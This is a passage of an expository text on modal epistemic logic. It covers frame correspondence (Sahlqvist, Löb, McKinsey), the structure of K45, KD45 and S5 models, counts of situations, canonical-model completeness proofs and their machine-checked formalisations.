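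Henrik Sahlqvist's theorem of 1975 generalises this to a large class of formulas recognisable by their shape. Typically, these are implications whose "if" part is built with "and", "or" and ◊ from basic propositions that may have any number of K's in front of them, and whose "then" part has every basic proposition under an even number of negations. The restriction on the "if" part ensures that there are smallest valuations to test, and the restriction on the "then" part ensures that if this part holds under a smallest valuation, it also holds under any larger one. One can compute the first-order condition from the formula. Sahlqvist formulas are also *canonical*, which means that adding one to system K as an axiom gives a system complete for the frames that the formula defines. *Algebraic modal correspondence* (2016) describes the theory as a way to understand the "meaning" of modal axioms,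 many of which came from outside mathematics. *Algorithmic correspondence and canonicity for non-distributive logics* (2016) explains that the ALBA algorithm computes the condition for a strictly larger class, the inductive formulas, and proves at the same time that they are canonical.

Not every modal formula matches a first-order condition. The best-known example is Löb's formula, K(Kp → p) → Kp, an axiom of the logic in which K means "it is provable that". It defines the frames that are transitive and have no infinite path of arrows (a loop counts as an infinite path). Suppose it fails at a world s of a transitive frame, so that K(Kp → p) is true at s and Kp is false. Then p is false at some world accessible from s. Since Kp → p is true at that world, Kp is false there, so that world has an arrow to a world where p is false. By transitivity, this next world is also accessible from s, so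 the same step applies to it, and repeating the step forever gives an infinite path.

No first-order sentence can describe exactly the frames for Löb's formula, which have no infinite paths. Suppose one did, and add to it the sentences "there is an arrow from a₁ to a₂", "there is an arrow from a₂ to a₃" and so on without end. A long enough finite chain satisfies the original sentence together with any finite number of the added ones. By the compactness theorem, some frame then satisfies them all and so has an infinite path, which contradicts the assumption. Löb's formula is also incompatible with K6, because every serial frame has infinite paths.

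McKinsey's formula, K◊p → ◊Kp, is shorter but harder to analyse. Its "if" part has ◊ inside K, so it is true only if each accessible world has access to some world where p is true. Those worlds can be chosen in many ways, and in general there is no smallest set of worlds for p that works. *Frames* proves that the formula has no first-order equivalent by constructing an uncountable frame on which it is valid and a countable part of that frame on which it is not, although both satisfy the same first-order sentences.

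*Algorithmic Correspondence and Completeness in Modal Logic* notes that it is undecidable whether a modal formula has a first-order equivalent. Any class of formulas that can be recognised mechanically, such as Sahlqvist's, must therefore leave out some formulas that have one. For example, McKinsey's formula in conjunction with K4 matches a first-order condition, but no Sahlqvist formula is equivalent to it.

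Conversely, some simple first-order conditions match no modal formula. One is irreflexivity, the condition that no world has a loop. Suppose a formula is valid on every irreflexive frame. Then it is valid on the frame with two worlds that have arrows only to each other. Take a single world with a loop, under any valuation, and copy its valuation to both worlds of the pair. All three worlds then satisfy the same formulas, so the formula is also valid on the looped world, whose frame is not irreflexive. Hence no axiom about belief can express the condition that an agent always rules out the actual world. *Frames* proves the same result by collapsing the natural numbers, in their usual order, into one looped point. Whether a first-order condition has a matching modal formula can again be undecidable, even over only the frames of a particular logic. *Modal definability in Euclidean modal logics*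 (Balbiani and Tinchev, 2025) determines for which logics containing K5 the problem is undecidable.

### A machine-checked version

*Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) formalises these results in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. The work is part of CSLib, a shared computer science library for Lean. For the language with one operator, Lean has checked both directions of six equivalences. Four are those for K3, K4, K5 and K6, all in the ◊ form. The other two are that φ → K◊φ is valid exactly when R is symmetric, and that ◊Kφ → K◊φ is valid exactly when R has the "diamond property", meaning that if sRt and sRu, then some world is accessible from both t and u. The library also proves that K2 is valid on every frame.

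Girlando and Montesi collected rules about modal formulas for one of Lean's automated provers. In the easy directions, these rules are enough for the prover to derive each axiom from its condition. In the harder directions, they had to supply a valuation that exposes the violation, as in the proofs by hand, before the prover could finish the argument.

Lean also makes explicit an assumption that textbooks usually leave unstated. The theorem that K3 implies reflexivity requires the language to have at least one basic proposition. Without one, two worlds with arrows only to each other would be a counterexample, because no formula could distinguish them, so every instance of K3 would be valid on that frame.

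The library proves more general versions of the results for K3, K4, K5 and the symmetry axiom, in which an operator can take several formulas. The operator's accessibility relation then leads from a world to a list of worlds, one for each formula. To generalise reflexivity, Girlando and Montesi define the *diagonal* of this relation, which connects w to w′ if the relation leads from w to the list that has w′ in every place. The generalised K3 is valid exactly when the diagonal is reflexive. With a single formula, the list has one entry and the diagonal is R itself.

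They also define fifteen logics, each as the set of formulas valid in all models whose relation meets certain conditions, and prove that narrowing a class of models can only add valid formulas. The background section of their paper also claims the converse, that if one class validates every formula another does, the first is contained in the second. Lean has checked only the original claim, and the converse is false. The equivalence frames are a wider class than the frames in which every world is accessible from every world, but both classes validate the same formulas, as the Open Logic Project proves.

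The library defines its logics by their models, so it does not yet contain axiom systems or proofs that they are complete. Girlando and Montesi leave proof systems to future work. For S5, completeness proofs in Lean already exist in *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (2019) and in Li's *Formalization of PAL·S5 in Proof Assistant* (2020), whose roughly 1,600 lines of code also cover the logic of public announcements.

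## What do the models of K45, KD45 and S5 look like?

An S5 frame has a reflexive, transitive and Euclidean relation. Any such relation is also symmetric, so it is an equivalence relation. This follows from a lemma whose proof *Completeness and Complexity* leaves as an exercise. The lemma also explains why logics of belief use the Euclidean condition, which looks less natural than symmetry.

### How the five properties depend on each other

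*(a) If R is reflexive and Euclidean, it is symmetric and transitive.* For symmetry, suppose sRt. Since R is reflexive, sRs. So t and s are both accessible from s, and the Euclidean condition gives tRs. For transitivity, suppose sRt and tRu. By symmetry, tRs. So s and u are both accessible from t, and the Euclidean condition gives sRu.

*(b) If R is symmetric and transitive, it is Euclidean.* Suppose sRt and sRu. By symmetry, tRs. Transitivity applied to tRs and sRu gives tRu.

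*(c) The following conditions on a relation are equivalent: it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive (an equivalence relation); it is symmetric, transitive and serial; it is reflexive and Euclidean.* The first condition implies the second because every reflexive relation is serial. Now suppose R is symmetric, transitive and serial. It is Euclidean by (b). It is also reflexive: for any world s, there is some t with sRt because R is serial, so tRs by symmetry and sRs by transitivity. So R meets the third condition, which implies the first by (a).

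The name "Euclidean" comes from the first axiom in Euclid's *Elements*, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Equality is reflexive, so by (a) the axiom implies that it is also symmetric and transitive.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also note that a reflexive Euclidean relation is an equivalence relation, so transitivity is redundant in the conditions for S5. K45 and KD45 still need it. For example, suppose a model has three worlds s, t and u, where t and u have arrows to each other and to themselves, and s has an arrow only to t. This relation is serial and Euclidean but not transitive, because there is no arrow from s to u. If p is true at t and false at u, the agent at s believes p without believing that she believes it.

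### Why belief needs the Euclidean condition

People can have false beliefs, so a logic of belief must do without K3, and its frames need not be reflexive. But we can't model consistent belief by dropping the reflexivity requirement and keeping symmetry and transitivity. Consistency requires R to be serial, and by (c) a symmetric, transitive and serial relation is reflexive. K3 would then be valid again, and the agent could have no false beliefs.

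If we give up seriality as well, the agent can have false beliefs, but only at worlds where her beliefs are inconsistent. By the argument in (c), any world with an arrow leaving it in a symmetric and transitive frame also has a loop. So each world either has a loop or has no arrows at all. At a world with a loop, everything she believes is true, while at a world with no arrows she believes every formula, including contradictions.

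The false-belief version of the rain example shows why symmetry is unsuitable for belief. At s it is raining, and the agent considers only the dry world t possible. Symmetry would require an arrow from t back to s, so at t she would have to consider rain possible. But at t, as at s, she is convinced that it is dry. Symmetry matches the axiom φ → K◊φ, under which the agent believes that she considers φ possible whenever φ is true. This is reasonable for knowledge, but someone who wrongly believes that it is dry does not consider rain possible, and if she is introspective she won't believe that she does.

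By (b), the Euclidean condition is weaker than symmetry and transitivity together. It requires arrows among the worlds accessible from s but not an arrow back to s, so the real world can lie outside the set of worlds the agent considers possible, and she can be mistaken. Each accessible world must have an arrow to itself, so Kφ → φ is true at every accessible world, and K(Kφ → φ) is true at s for every φ. The agent therefore always believes that if she believes something, it is true.

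### The worlds accessible from one world

Let R be transitive and Euclidean, and let R(s) be the set of worlds accessible from s.

1. Suppose t and u are in R(s). The Euclidean condition gives tRu, including the loop tRt when u is t itself. So every world in R(s) is accessible from t.
2. Suppose t is in R(s) and tRv. Transitivity gives sRv, so v is in R(s). No world outside R(s) is accessible from t.

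Together, these steps show that R(t) = R(s) for every t in R(s). If R(s) is empty, this holds trivially. Otherwise R(s) is a *cluster*, a set in which every world has an arrow to every world in the set, including itself. No arrow leads out of this cluster.

Kφ therefore has the same truth value at s as at every world accessible from s, so the agent is fully introspective.

### Whole frames

*Modal logics of almost sure validities* (Sliusarev, 2024) describes the shape of every Euclidean frame, transitive or not. Let U be the set of worlds with at least one incoming arrow. By the Euclidean condition, each world in U has a loop, so R is reflexive and Euclidean within U. By (a), R is therefore an equivalence relation on U and divides it into clusters. A world outside U may have outgoing arrows, but they all lead to the same cluster, since the worlds they lead to must be accessible from each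 other.

In a frame that is Euclidean but not transitive, an outside world can have arrows to only part of a cluster, as s does in the three-world example above. Transitivity rules this out. The frames for the three systems therefore look like this:

- A K45 frame consists of clusters and outside worlds, and each outside world has arrows either to the whole of one cluster or to nothing.
- A KD45 frame is the same, except that each outside world must have arrows to a cluster.
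- An S5 frame consists of clusters only.

Transitivity greatly reduces the number of possible frames. A frame is *connected* if one can get from any world to any other by following arrows forwards or backwards. In a connected KD45 frame, every world has arrows to exactly the worlds in a single cluster, so choosing the cluster fixes the frame. The cluster can be any nonempty set of worlds, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 connected frames on n labelled worlds, or 1,023 on ten. If the relation only has to be serial and Euclidean, Sliusarev's formula gives more than 13 billion connected frames on ten worlds. S5 has only one connected frame on a given set of worlds, in which every world has an arrow to every world.

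Sliusarev used such counts to find out which formulas are valid on a random frame. As the number of worlds grows, the formulas whose probability of being valid on a KD45 frame approaches 1 are exactly the theorems of KD45, and the same holds for S5. A random connected KD45 frame with many worlds almost certainly has a cluster larger than any size fixed in advance and at least one world outside it, so it has room to reproduce any given finite counterexample.

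### Models without an accessibility relation

Whether a formula is true at s depends only on s and the worlds reachable from it by following arrows. In a transitive Euclidean model, these are s and the worlds in R(s), since any world reachable in several steps is also reachable in one. Deleting all other worlds does not change the truth value of any formula at the remaining ones. This is immediate for basic propositions, and it holds for ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ if it holds for φ and ψ. If it holds for φ, it also holds for Kφ, because no arrow led from a remaining world to a deleted one, and so the truth of Kφ still depends on φ at the same worlds.

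In the smaller model, every world has arrows to exactly the worlds in R(s). There is no longer any need to specify the relation. It is enough to give the real world s, the set A of worlds that the agent considers possible, and the valuation. *Completeness and Complexity* proves this for S5 and KD45 and sets the K45 case as an exercise:

- For S5, s belongs to A, so A is the whole model and every world is accessible from every world.
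- For KD45, A is nonempty, and s may or may not belong to it.
- For K45, A can also be empty.

Fred, if he is wrong about his son and drugs, fits the KD45 picture with s outside A.

The reduction for S5 also explains why no axiom can require an S5 frame to have only one cluster. If a formula fails at a world in a frame with many clusters, it also fails at that world in the frame consisting only of that world's cluster.

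Pietruszczak (2009) bases a semantics on these pictures in *Simplified Kripke style semantics for modal logics K45, KB4 and KD45*. A simplified frame is a nonempty set W of worlds with a subset A, where every world in W has exactly the worlds in A as its alternatives. K45 is the logic of all such frames, and KD45 is the logic of those in which A is nonempty. KB4, which adds the transitivity and symmetry axioms to K, requires A to be either empty or all of W. As before, this leaves only an agent who believes everything or one who is never wrong. Simplified frames cannot provide a semantics for any logic weaker than K45, because their accessibility relation is transitive and Euclidean whatever A is.

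All this assumes only one agent. With two, one agent's beliefs can vary across the worlds the other considers possible, and a single set A cannot represent that.

### Counting the situations

In a simplified model the same worlds are accessible from every world, so Kφ is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Two worlds that agree on the basic propositions therefore agree on every formula, and one can merge them. (The earlier example of two worlds with the same weather but different knowledge needed a second agent.)

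After merging, each world is an assignment of truth values to the basic propositions. A *situation* pairs the real assignment with the set of assignments that the agent considers possible. If the only basic proposition is "it is raining", there are two assignments, rain and dry, and four sets of them.

| Real world | Worlds held possible | What the agent believes about the rain | Systems that allow it |
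|---|---|---|---|
| rain | rain, dry | nothing either way | K45, KD45, S5 |
| rain | rain | that it is raining, correctly | K45, KD45, S5 |
| rain | dry | that it is dry, wrongly | K45, KD45 |
| rain | none | everything | K45 |
| dry | rain, dry | nothing either way | K45, KD45, S5 |
| dry | dry | that it is dry, correctly | K45, KD45, S5 |
| dry | rain | that it is raining, wrongly | K45, KD45 |
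| dry | none | everything | K45 |

The eight situations correspond to the eight ways of assigning truth values to p, Kp and K¬p. K45 allows all eight. KD45 rules out the two in which Kp and K¬p are both true, leaving six, and S5 also rules out the two in which the agent is wrong, leaving four. The ignorance version of the rain example contains the situations in the first and fifth rows, and the false-belief version contains those in the third and sixth.

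*Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* gives the general formulas. With n basic propositions there are N = 2ⁿ assignments, and the number of situations is:

- N × 2^N for K45, since the real world can be any assignment and A any set of them;
- N × (2^N − 1) for KD45, since A cannot be empty;
- N × 2^(N−1) for S5, since A must contain the real world, which leaves a free choice only for the other N − 1 assignments.

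| Basic propositions | K45 | KD45 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 32 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 2,040 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,560 | 524,288 |

The S5 count is always half the K45 count, because half of all sets of assignments contain any given one.

These formulas are correct only if no two situations on the list satisfy exactly the same formulas. If two situations have different real assignments, some basic proposition is true in one and false in the other. If their sets differ, some assignment belongs to only one of the sets. Let c be the conjunction that describes this assignment in full, such as p ∧ ¬q. Then K¬c, which means that the agent rules the assignment out, is false in the situation whose set contains the assignment and true in the other.

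It follows from the same descriptions that one never needs a K inside another K. The real assignment and the truth values of all the formulas K¬c determine the situation, and any formula is equivalent to a disjunction of descriptions of the situations in which it is true. The maximum-entropy paper uses Kc instead of K¬c, but that works only when there is a single basic proposition. Suppose p and q are both true, and compare an agent who knows only p with one who knows only q. Neither knows which full description is correct, so every Kc is false for both of them. K¬(¬p ∧ q) distinguishes them, because only the agent who knows p can rule out that p is false and q is true.

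With finitely many basic propositions, K45, KD45 and S5 therefore have only finitely many non-equivalent formulas. Every set of situations has a formula that is true in exactly those situations, so one basic proposition yields 2⁴ = 16 non-equivalent formulas in S5, 2⁶ = 64 in KD45 and 2⁸ = 256 in K45. System K has infinitely many. For example, K(false) is true in worlds that no arrow leaves, KK(false) is true in worlds where no path of two arrows starts, and so on, and no two of these formulas are equivalent.

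The maximum-entropy paper counts situations in order to assign probabilities to them. If nothing is known about p, its probability should be 1/2. Giving the four S5 situations equal probability produces this result, because p is true in exactly two of them. S5 allows only three combinations of truth values for p and Kp, because Kp cannot be true when p is false. Giving these combinations equal probability would make the probability of p 2/3, since p is true in two of them. (The paper prints 1/3, which is the probability of ¬p.)

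The probability that the agent knows something still depends on the choice of language. With one basic proposition p, the agent knows whether p in two of the four situations, so the probability is 1/2. If the language also contains an unrelated proposition q, each real assignment belongs to eight sets of assignments. The assignments all agree about p in only two of those sets, so the probability falls to 1/4. A third proposition reduces it to 1/16. Unless the data favour particular formulas, adding propositions to the language makes the agent seem to know less.

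## How are the systems proved sound and complete?

In every S5 model, K(p ∨ Kq) has the same truth value as Kp ∨ Kq at every world. Because of equivalences like this one, every formula is equivalent in S5 to one with no K inside another K. The validity of such an equivalence doesn't by itself show that the S5 axioms can prove it, but the completeness theorem guarantees a proof of every formula that is valid in all S5 models.

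There is one such theorem for each system. For every formula φ:

- System K proves φ if and only if φ is valid in the class of all models.
- K45 proves φ if and only if φ is valid in the class of models whose relation is transitive and Euclidean.
- KD45 proves φ if and only if φ is valid in the class of models whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean.
- S5 proves φ if and only if φ is valid in the class of models whose relation is an equivalence relation.

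The "only if" half of each statement is soundness, and the "if" half is completeness.

### Soundness

If a model M is in a system's class, then every line of any proof in that system is valid in M. We prove this by induction on the length of the proof. We assume that all the lines before a given line are valid in M and look at how that line got into the proof.

- It may be an instance of K1. At any world, each formula of the form Kφ is either true or false, so the world corresponds to a row of the truth table, and a tautology is true on every row.
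- It may be an instance of another axiom. K2 is valid in every model, and each of K3 to K6 is valid in every model whose relation has the matching property.
- It may follow from earlier lines by modus ponens or generalization. Both rules preserve truth throughout a model, so the new line is valid in M too.

Generalization is the reason for making the induction about validity in M, since it does not preserve truth at a single world.

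The soundness proof uses only the easier half of each frame proof, which derives the axiom from the property of R. Soundness also implies that none of the four systems proves "false", because a model with a single world that can access itself belongs to all four classes, and "false" is not true there.

### Consistent formulas

Completeness is harder to prove, because knowing that φ is valid does not show how to derive it. The usual proof therefore starts from a formula that cannot be derived in the system and builds a model in which that formula fails.

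A formula φ is *consistent* with a system if the system does not prove ¬φ. For example, p ∧ K¬p means that it is raining and the agent believes that it is not. This formula is inconsistent with S5, because K¬p → ¬p is an instance of K3. It is consistent with KD45, because it is true at s in the false-belief version of the rain example. That version is a KD45 model, and by soundness KD45 cannot prove the negation of a formula that is true somewhere in one of its models.

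Soundness thus implies that any formula true at some world of a model in the class is consistent. Completeness follows from the converse:

*Every consistent formula is true at some world of some model in the system's class.*

To see why this is enough, suppose that the system does not prove φ. Then it does not prove ¬¬φ either, because φ follows from ¬¬φ by propositional logic. So ¬φ is consistent and, by the claim, ¬φ is true at some world of a model in the class. Therefore φ is not valid in the class.

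We now have to construct a model knowing only that some formula is consistent. Since we have only formulas to build it from, its worlds will be sets of formulas.

### Maximal consistent sets

In the ignorance version of the rain example, the formulas true at s include p, ¬Kp, ¬K¬p and K¬Kp. The set of *all* formulas true at s describes that world as fully as the language allows. Adding any other formula would produce a contradiction, because its negation is already in the set. The completeness proof uses sets like this one as worlds.

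A finite set of formulas is consistent if the conjunction of its members is consistent. An infinite set is consistent if all its finite subsets are. This definition is sensible because a proof is finite and so can use only finitely many members of the set. A set is *maximal consistent* if it is consistent and adding any formula not already in it would make it inconsistent.

Every consistent set F of formulas is contained in a maximal consistent set, a result known as Lindenbaum's theorem. To construct such a set, we list all the formulas of the language as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on. Starting with F, we go through the list once and add each formula that keeps the set consistent. F* is the set containing everything in F and every formula added.

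F* is consistent because any finite subset of it was contained in the set at some stage, and the set was consistent at every stage. F* is also maximal. If a formula is not in F*, we skipped it because it was inconsistent with the set at that stage, so it is also inconsistent with the larger set F*.

The outcome can depend on the order of the list. Suppose we start from {¬Kp} in S5. If the list begins with p and then K¬p, we add p and skip K¬p, because K3 makes them incompatible, and we get a world where it is raining. If K¬p comes first and p second, we add K¬p and skip p, and we get a world where it is dry and the agent knows it. In KD45 we add both formulas in either order, and we get a world where it is raining but the agent believes it is dry.

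Bruno Bentzen's proof in *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* adds the negation of a formula instead of skipping it, which makes it obvious that the final set contains either φ or ¬φ for every φ. Both versions assume that one can number the formulas. For a language with uncountably many basic propositions, Zorn's lemma from set theory gives the same result.

Maximal consistent sets have two properties that the rest of the proof depends on.

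*For every formula φ, a maximal consistent set F contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ.* It cannot contain both, because ¬(φ ∧ ¬φ) is a tautology. Suppose it contained neither. Since F is maximal, adding φ would make it inconsistent, so for some conjunction α of members of F the system proves α → ¬φ. Adding ¬φ would also make F inconsistent, so for some conjunction β of members of F the system proves β → φ. The system therefore proves ¬(α ∧ β), which contradicts the consistency of F.

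*F contains every formula that its members provably imply.* Suppose α₁ to αₖ are in F and the system proves (α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₖ) → ψ. Then ¬ψ cannot be in F, so ψ is in F. It follows that φ ∧ ψ is in F exactly when φ and ψ both are, and that F contains every formula the system proves, including all instances of its axioms.

### The canonical model of system K

The *canonical model* of system K is a single model that contains a counterexample to every formula K does not prove. Its worlds are all the sets of formulas that are maximal consistent in K. From here on, V, W and X stand for such sets, so V no longer means a valuation. A basic proposition p is true at V if p is a member of V.

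To define the accessibility relation, let V/K be the set of all formulas φ for which Kφ is in V. This set is what the agent believes at V. W is accessible from V if every formula in V/K is in W. So the agent considers W possible unless W contradicts something she believes.

The main step is the *truth lemma*: a formula is true at V exactly when it is a member of V. We prove it by induction on the structure of the formula, assuming the result for the formula's parts and deriving it for the whole.

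The lemma holds for a basic proposition by the definition of the valuation. It holds for ¬φ because V contains ¬φ exactly when it does not contain φ, and for φ ∧ ψ because V contains the conjunction exactly when it contains both φ and ψ. The remaining case is a formula of the form Kψ.

Suppose first that Kψ is in V. Then ψ is in V/K, so it is in every W accessible from V. By the induction assumption, ψ is true at each of these worlds, and so Kψ is true at V.

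Now suppose that Kψ is not in V. We need a world W accessible from V where ψ is false. W must contain everything in V/K, together with ¬ψ. If these formulas form a consistent set, we can use Lindenbaum's theorem to extend it to a maximal consistent set, which is the W we need.

So we have to show that this set is consistent. Suppose it is not. Then finitely many members of V/K are enough to rule out ¬ψ. Say there are two of them, φ₁ and φ₂. The system then has the following proof:

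1. φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ), since φ₁, φ₂ and ¬ψ are inconsistent.
2. K(φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ)), from line 1 by generalization.
3. Kφ₁ → K(φ₂ → ψ), from line 2 by K2.
4. K(φ₂ → ψ) → (Kφ₂ → Kψ), by K2.
5. Kφ₁ → (Kφ₂ → Kψ), from lines 3 and 4 by propositional logic.

Kφ₁ and Kφ₂ are both in V, because φ₁ and φ₂ are in V/K. V contains whatever its members provably imply, so Kψ is in V, which contradicts our assumption. If there are more than two formulas, we apply K2 once for each. If there are none, ψ is provable, so Kψ is provable by generalization and is therefore in V.

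Only this step of the completeness proof uses K2 and generalization. The facts about maximal consistent sets needed only K1 and modus ponens. The step would fail for an agent who doesn't draw the consequences of her beliefs. She could believe φ₁ and φ₂ but not ψ, even though ψ is true in every world that fits her beliefs.

Some canonical worlds have no worlds accessible from them. K(false) is consistent with system K, so some canonical world V contains it. "False" is then in V/K, and no consistent set can contain "false", so no world is accessible from V. The truth lemma still holds at V because K(false) provably implies Kψ for every ψ, so V contains every Kψ.

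Completeness now follows. If φ is consistent, Lindenbaum's theorem extends {φ} to a maximal consistent set V, and by the truth lemma φ is true at the world V. The class for system K contains all models, including the canonical one. A formula is therefore provable in K exactly when it is valid in the canonical model.

### What the other axioms do to the canonical relation

K45, KD45 and S5 each have their own canonical model, whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets of that system. The proof of the truth lemma used only K1, K2 and the two rules, so it works unchanged for all of them. We must still show that the canonical relation has the properties the class requires. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the arguments for K3 and K4 and leaves those for K5 and K6 as exercises.

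*K3 makes the canonical relation reflexive.* Suppose Kφ is in V. The formula Kφ → φ is also in V because it is an axiom, so φ is in V. Hence every formula in V/K is in V, and V is accessible from itself.

*K4 makes the accessibility relation transitive.* Suppose W is accessible from V, and X from W. If Kφ is in V, then KKφ is in V by K4. So Kφ is in W, and φ is in X. Therefore X is accessible from V.

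*K5 makes the accessibility relation Euclidean.* Suppose W and X are both accessible from V. To show that X is accessible from W, we take any formula Kφ in W and show that φ is in X. Since X is accessible from V, it is enough to show that Kφ is in V. Suppose Kφ is not in V. Then ¬Kφ is in V, and by K5 so is K¬Kφ. Since W is accessible from V, ¬Kφ is in W. But W contains Kφ and is consistent, so this is impossible. Hence Kφ is in V, and φ is in X.

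*K6 makes it serial.* Here we have to find a new world, whereas the other three cases only required an arrow between worlds we already had. Given V, we need some W that contains all of V/K. By Lindenbaum's theorem, such a W exists if V/K is consistent. Suppose V/K is inconsistent. Then finitely many of its members, φ₁ to φₖ, provably imply "false". By generalization and K2, as in the truth lemma, Kφ₁ to Kφₖ provably imply K(false). Since Kφ₁ to Kφₖ are in V, so is K(false). But V also contains the axiom ¬K(false), so V would be inconsistent.

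The arguments for K3, K4 and K5 are similar to those for harmless arrows in an arbitrary model. By the truth lemma, an arrow in the canonical model is harmless exactly when the canonical relation already includes it, so adding any missing arrow would change what the agent believes.

Each argument depends on one axiom and works in any system that contains that axiom, K1, K2 and the rules. So one can combine the results freely.

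| System | Axioms besides K1 and K2 | Canonical relation |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | no special property |
| K45 | K4, K5 | transitive, Euclidean |
| KD45 | K4, K5, K6 | transitive, Euclidean, serial |
| S5 | K3, K4, K5 | reflexive, transitive, Euclidean, and so an equivalence relation |

The canonical model of each system belongs to the class of models that matches it. Every formula consistent with the system is true at some world of that model, so all four systems are complete.

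### Canonical models with one basic proposition

If "it is raining" is the only basic proposition, the canonical models of K45, KD45 and S5 are small enough to draw. Each model's relation is transitive and Euclidean, so the formulas true at any canonical world are those true in one of the eight situations in the earlier table. Conversely, by soundness, the formulas true in any situation a system allows form a maximal consistent set. The canonical model therefore has eight worlds for K45, six for KD45 and four for S5.

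In two of the four S5 worlds, the agent does not know whether it is raining. These two worlds form a cluster, which is the ignorance version of the example. The world where she knows it is raining has access only to itself, as does the world where she knows it is dry.

KD45 adds the two worlds in which she is wrong. From the world where it rains and she believes it is dry, the only arrow leads to the world where it is dry and she believes so, and the worlds this arrow connects make up the false-belief version. K45 adds two more worlds, one rainy and one dry, in which she believes everything and from which no arrow leaves.

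The canonical model of K is infinite even with one basic proposition. Formulas true at the same canonical worlds are provably equivalent, so if the model had finitely many worlds, there would be only finitely many non-equivalent formulas, and K has infinitely many.

### Infinitely many premises

Lindenbaum's theorem applies to infinite sets of formulas as well as to single formulas, so the canonical model gives a stronger result than the four statements at the start. For each system, all the formulas in any consistent set, finite or infinite, are true together at one world of some model in the corresponding class.

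Suppose that in every model in the class, ψ is true at each world where all the premises in some infinite set are true. Then finitely many of those premises provably imply ψ. Otherwise the premises would be consistent with ¬ψ, and at some world in a model in the class they would all be true and ψ false. Logicians call this property *strong completeness*, and Bentzen's theorem for S5 has this form.

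The completeness result holds when premises need only be true at the world in question. If they must be true at every world in the model, then Kp follows from p, but the restricted generalization rule that Bentzen uses cannot derive it. *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* notes that the system is not complete in this second sense, but becomes so if the restriction is lifted.

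### Why completeness differs from frame correspondence

K3 is valid on exactly the reflexive frames, K4 on exactly the transitive ones, and so on. The completeness theorems do not follow from these correspondence results, which only identify the frames on which each axiom is valid. To be complete, a system must also prove every other formula valid on those frames.

A system can be complete for many classes of frames, even though it defines only one. S5 is complete for equivalence relations and also for the narrower class of models in which every world is accessible from every world. If S5 does not prove φ, then φ is false at some world of the canonical model, and it remains false there if we delete every world outside that world's equivalence class.

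The axioms of S5 are valid on frames with any number of clusters, not just one. The canonical model of S5 has more than one cluster, because some of its worlds contain Kp, others contain K¬p, and no arrow can run between the two kinds. The extra step of deleting worlds is therefore necessary. The same step shows that KD45 is complete for models consisting of a real world and a single cluster, whether or not the real world is in the cluster.

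System K gives another example. An exercise in *Completeness and Complexity* "unwinds" a model into a tree. The worlds of the new model are the finite paths that start at a world s of the original model and follow its arrows. Each path has arrows to the paths that extend it by one step. A basic proposition is true at a path if it is true at the last world on that path. By induction, every formula has the same truth value at a path as at its last world.

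No path is one step longer than itself, so the tree has no loops. Any formula that K does not prove fails somewhere in the canonical model, and therefore also in a model without loops. So K is complete for irreflexive models as well as for all models. Assuming that an agent always rules out the actual world adds no laws in this language, which fits the earlier result that no formula defines irreflexivity.

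A formula can also define a class of frames but be too weak as an axiom to prove everything valid on them. The formula K(Kp ↔ p) → Kp, where ↔ means "if and only if", is valid on the same frames as Löb's formula, K(Kp → p) → Kp. All of these frames are transitive, so K4 is valid on them. But adding K(Kp ↔ p) → Kp to system K does not make K4 provable. The resulting system is therefore incomplete for these frames, and since no other frames validate it, it is incomplete for every class of frames.

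The logic with Löb's own formula is complete, but this cannot be proved with the canonical model. Consider the infinite set of formulas ◊p₁, K(p₁ → ◊p₂), K(p₂ → ◊p₃) and so on. Any finite number of them are true together at the first world of a long enough finite chain. Each world in the chain has arrows to all later ones, and p₁ is true only at the second world, p₂ only at the third, and so on. Löb's formula is valid on such a chain, so the whole set is consistent, and some canonical world V contains it.

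Since ◊p₁ is true at V, an arrow leads from V to a world where p₁ is true. At that world p₁ → ◊p₂ is true, so an arrow leads from it to a second world, where p₂ is true. Löb's logic proves K4, so its canonical relation is transitive and the second world is also accessible from V. So p₂ → ◊p₃ is true there, and the path continues without end. But a frame with an infinite path does not validate Löb's formula. The canonical model therefore lies outside the class for which the logic is complete.

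This cannot happen with K3 to K6. Each is a Sahlqvist formula when written with ◊, so Sahlqvist's theorem guarantees that the canonical frame has the properties that match these axioms.

### Who proved what

Kripke proved completeness results before anyone used canonical models for them. According to the notes to *Completeness and Complexity*, he published a proof for S5 with quantifiers in 1959, using a systematic search for a counterexample. In 1963 he extended the method to other propositional systems, including T (system K plus K3) and S4.

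The canonical model came a few years later. According to the notes, David Makinson (1966), David Kaplan (1966) and "Lemmon and/or Scott" (1977) seem to have arrived at the technique independently. Its use of maximal consistent sets goes back to Leon Henkin's completeness proof for first-order logic, so logicians call such proofs "Henkin-style".

Halpern and Moses were therefore not the first to prove that these systems are complete. The textbook chapter largely follows their 1992 paper and credits it with the idea for a new completeness proof. That proof covers a language with an operator for what a group would know if its members pooled their knowledge.

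Covering all four systems takes two sources. *Completeness and Complexity* proves the theorem for K, T, S4, S5 and KD45, and remarks that its results for KD45 need very little change for K45. Halpern explicitly lists K45 in Theorem 2.1 of the 1999 paper on set-theoretic completeness, and matches it to the class of Euclidean and transitive models. The theorem also covers K, T, S4 and S5 but not KD45, and Halpern states it as well known, without proof. K45 takes the least work in the proof of the three stronger systems, since it needs only the steps for K4 and K5.

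### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have written the completeness proofs in a form that a computer can check.

| Source | Program | Systems proved complete |
|---|---|---|
| Halkjær From | Isabelle/HOL | K, T, KB, K4, K5, S4, S5 |
| *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* | Lean 3 | S5 |
| Bilotta and colleagues | HOL Light | K, T, K4, S4, B, S5 and Löb's logic |

(K4 and K5 are here the systems that add positive or negative introspection to system K. KB adds the symmetry axiom φ → K◊φ to system K, and B adds it to T.)

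The earliest of the three is Asta Halkjær From's *Epistemic Logic: Completeness of Modal Logics* (2018), an entry in Isabelle's archive of formal proofs. Its proof for system K follows *Reasoning About Knowledge*. Bentzen, writing a year later, knew of no earlier machine-checked proof in Henkin's style for propositional modal logic.

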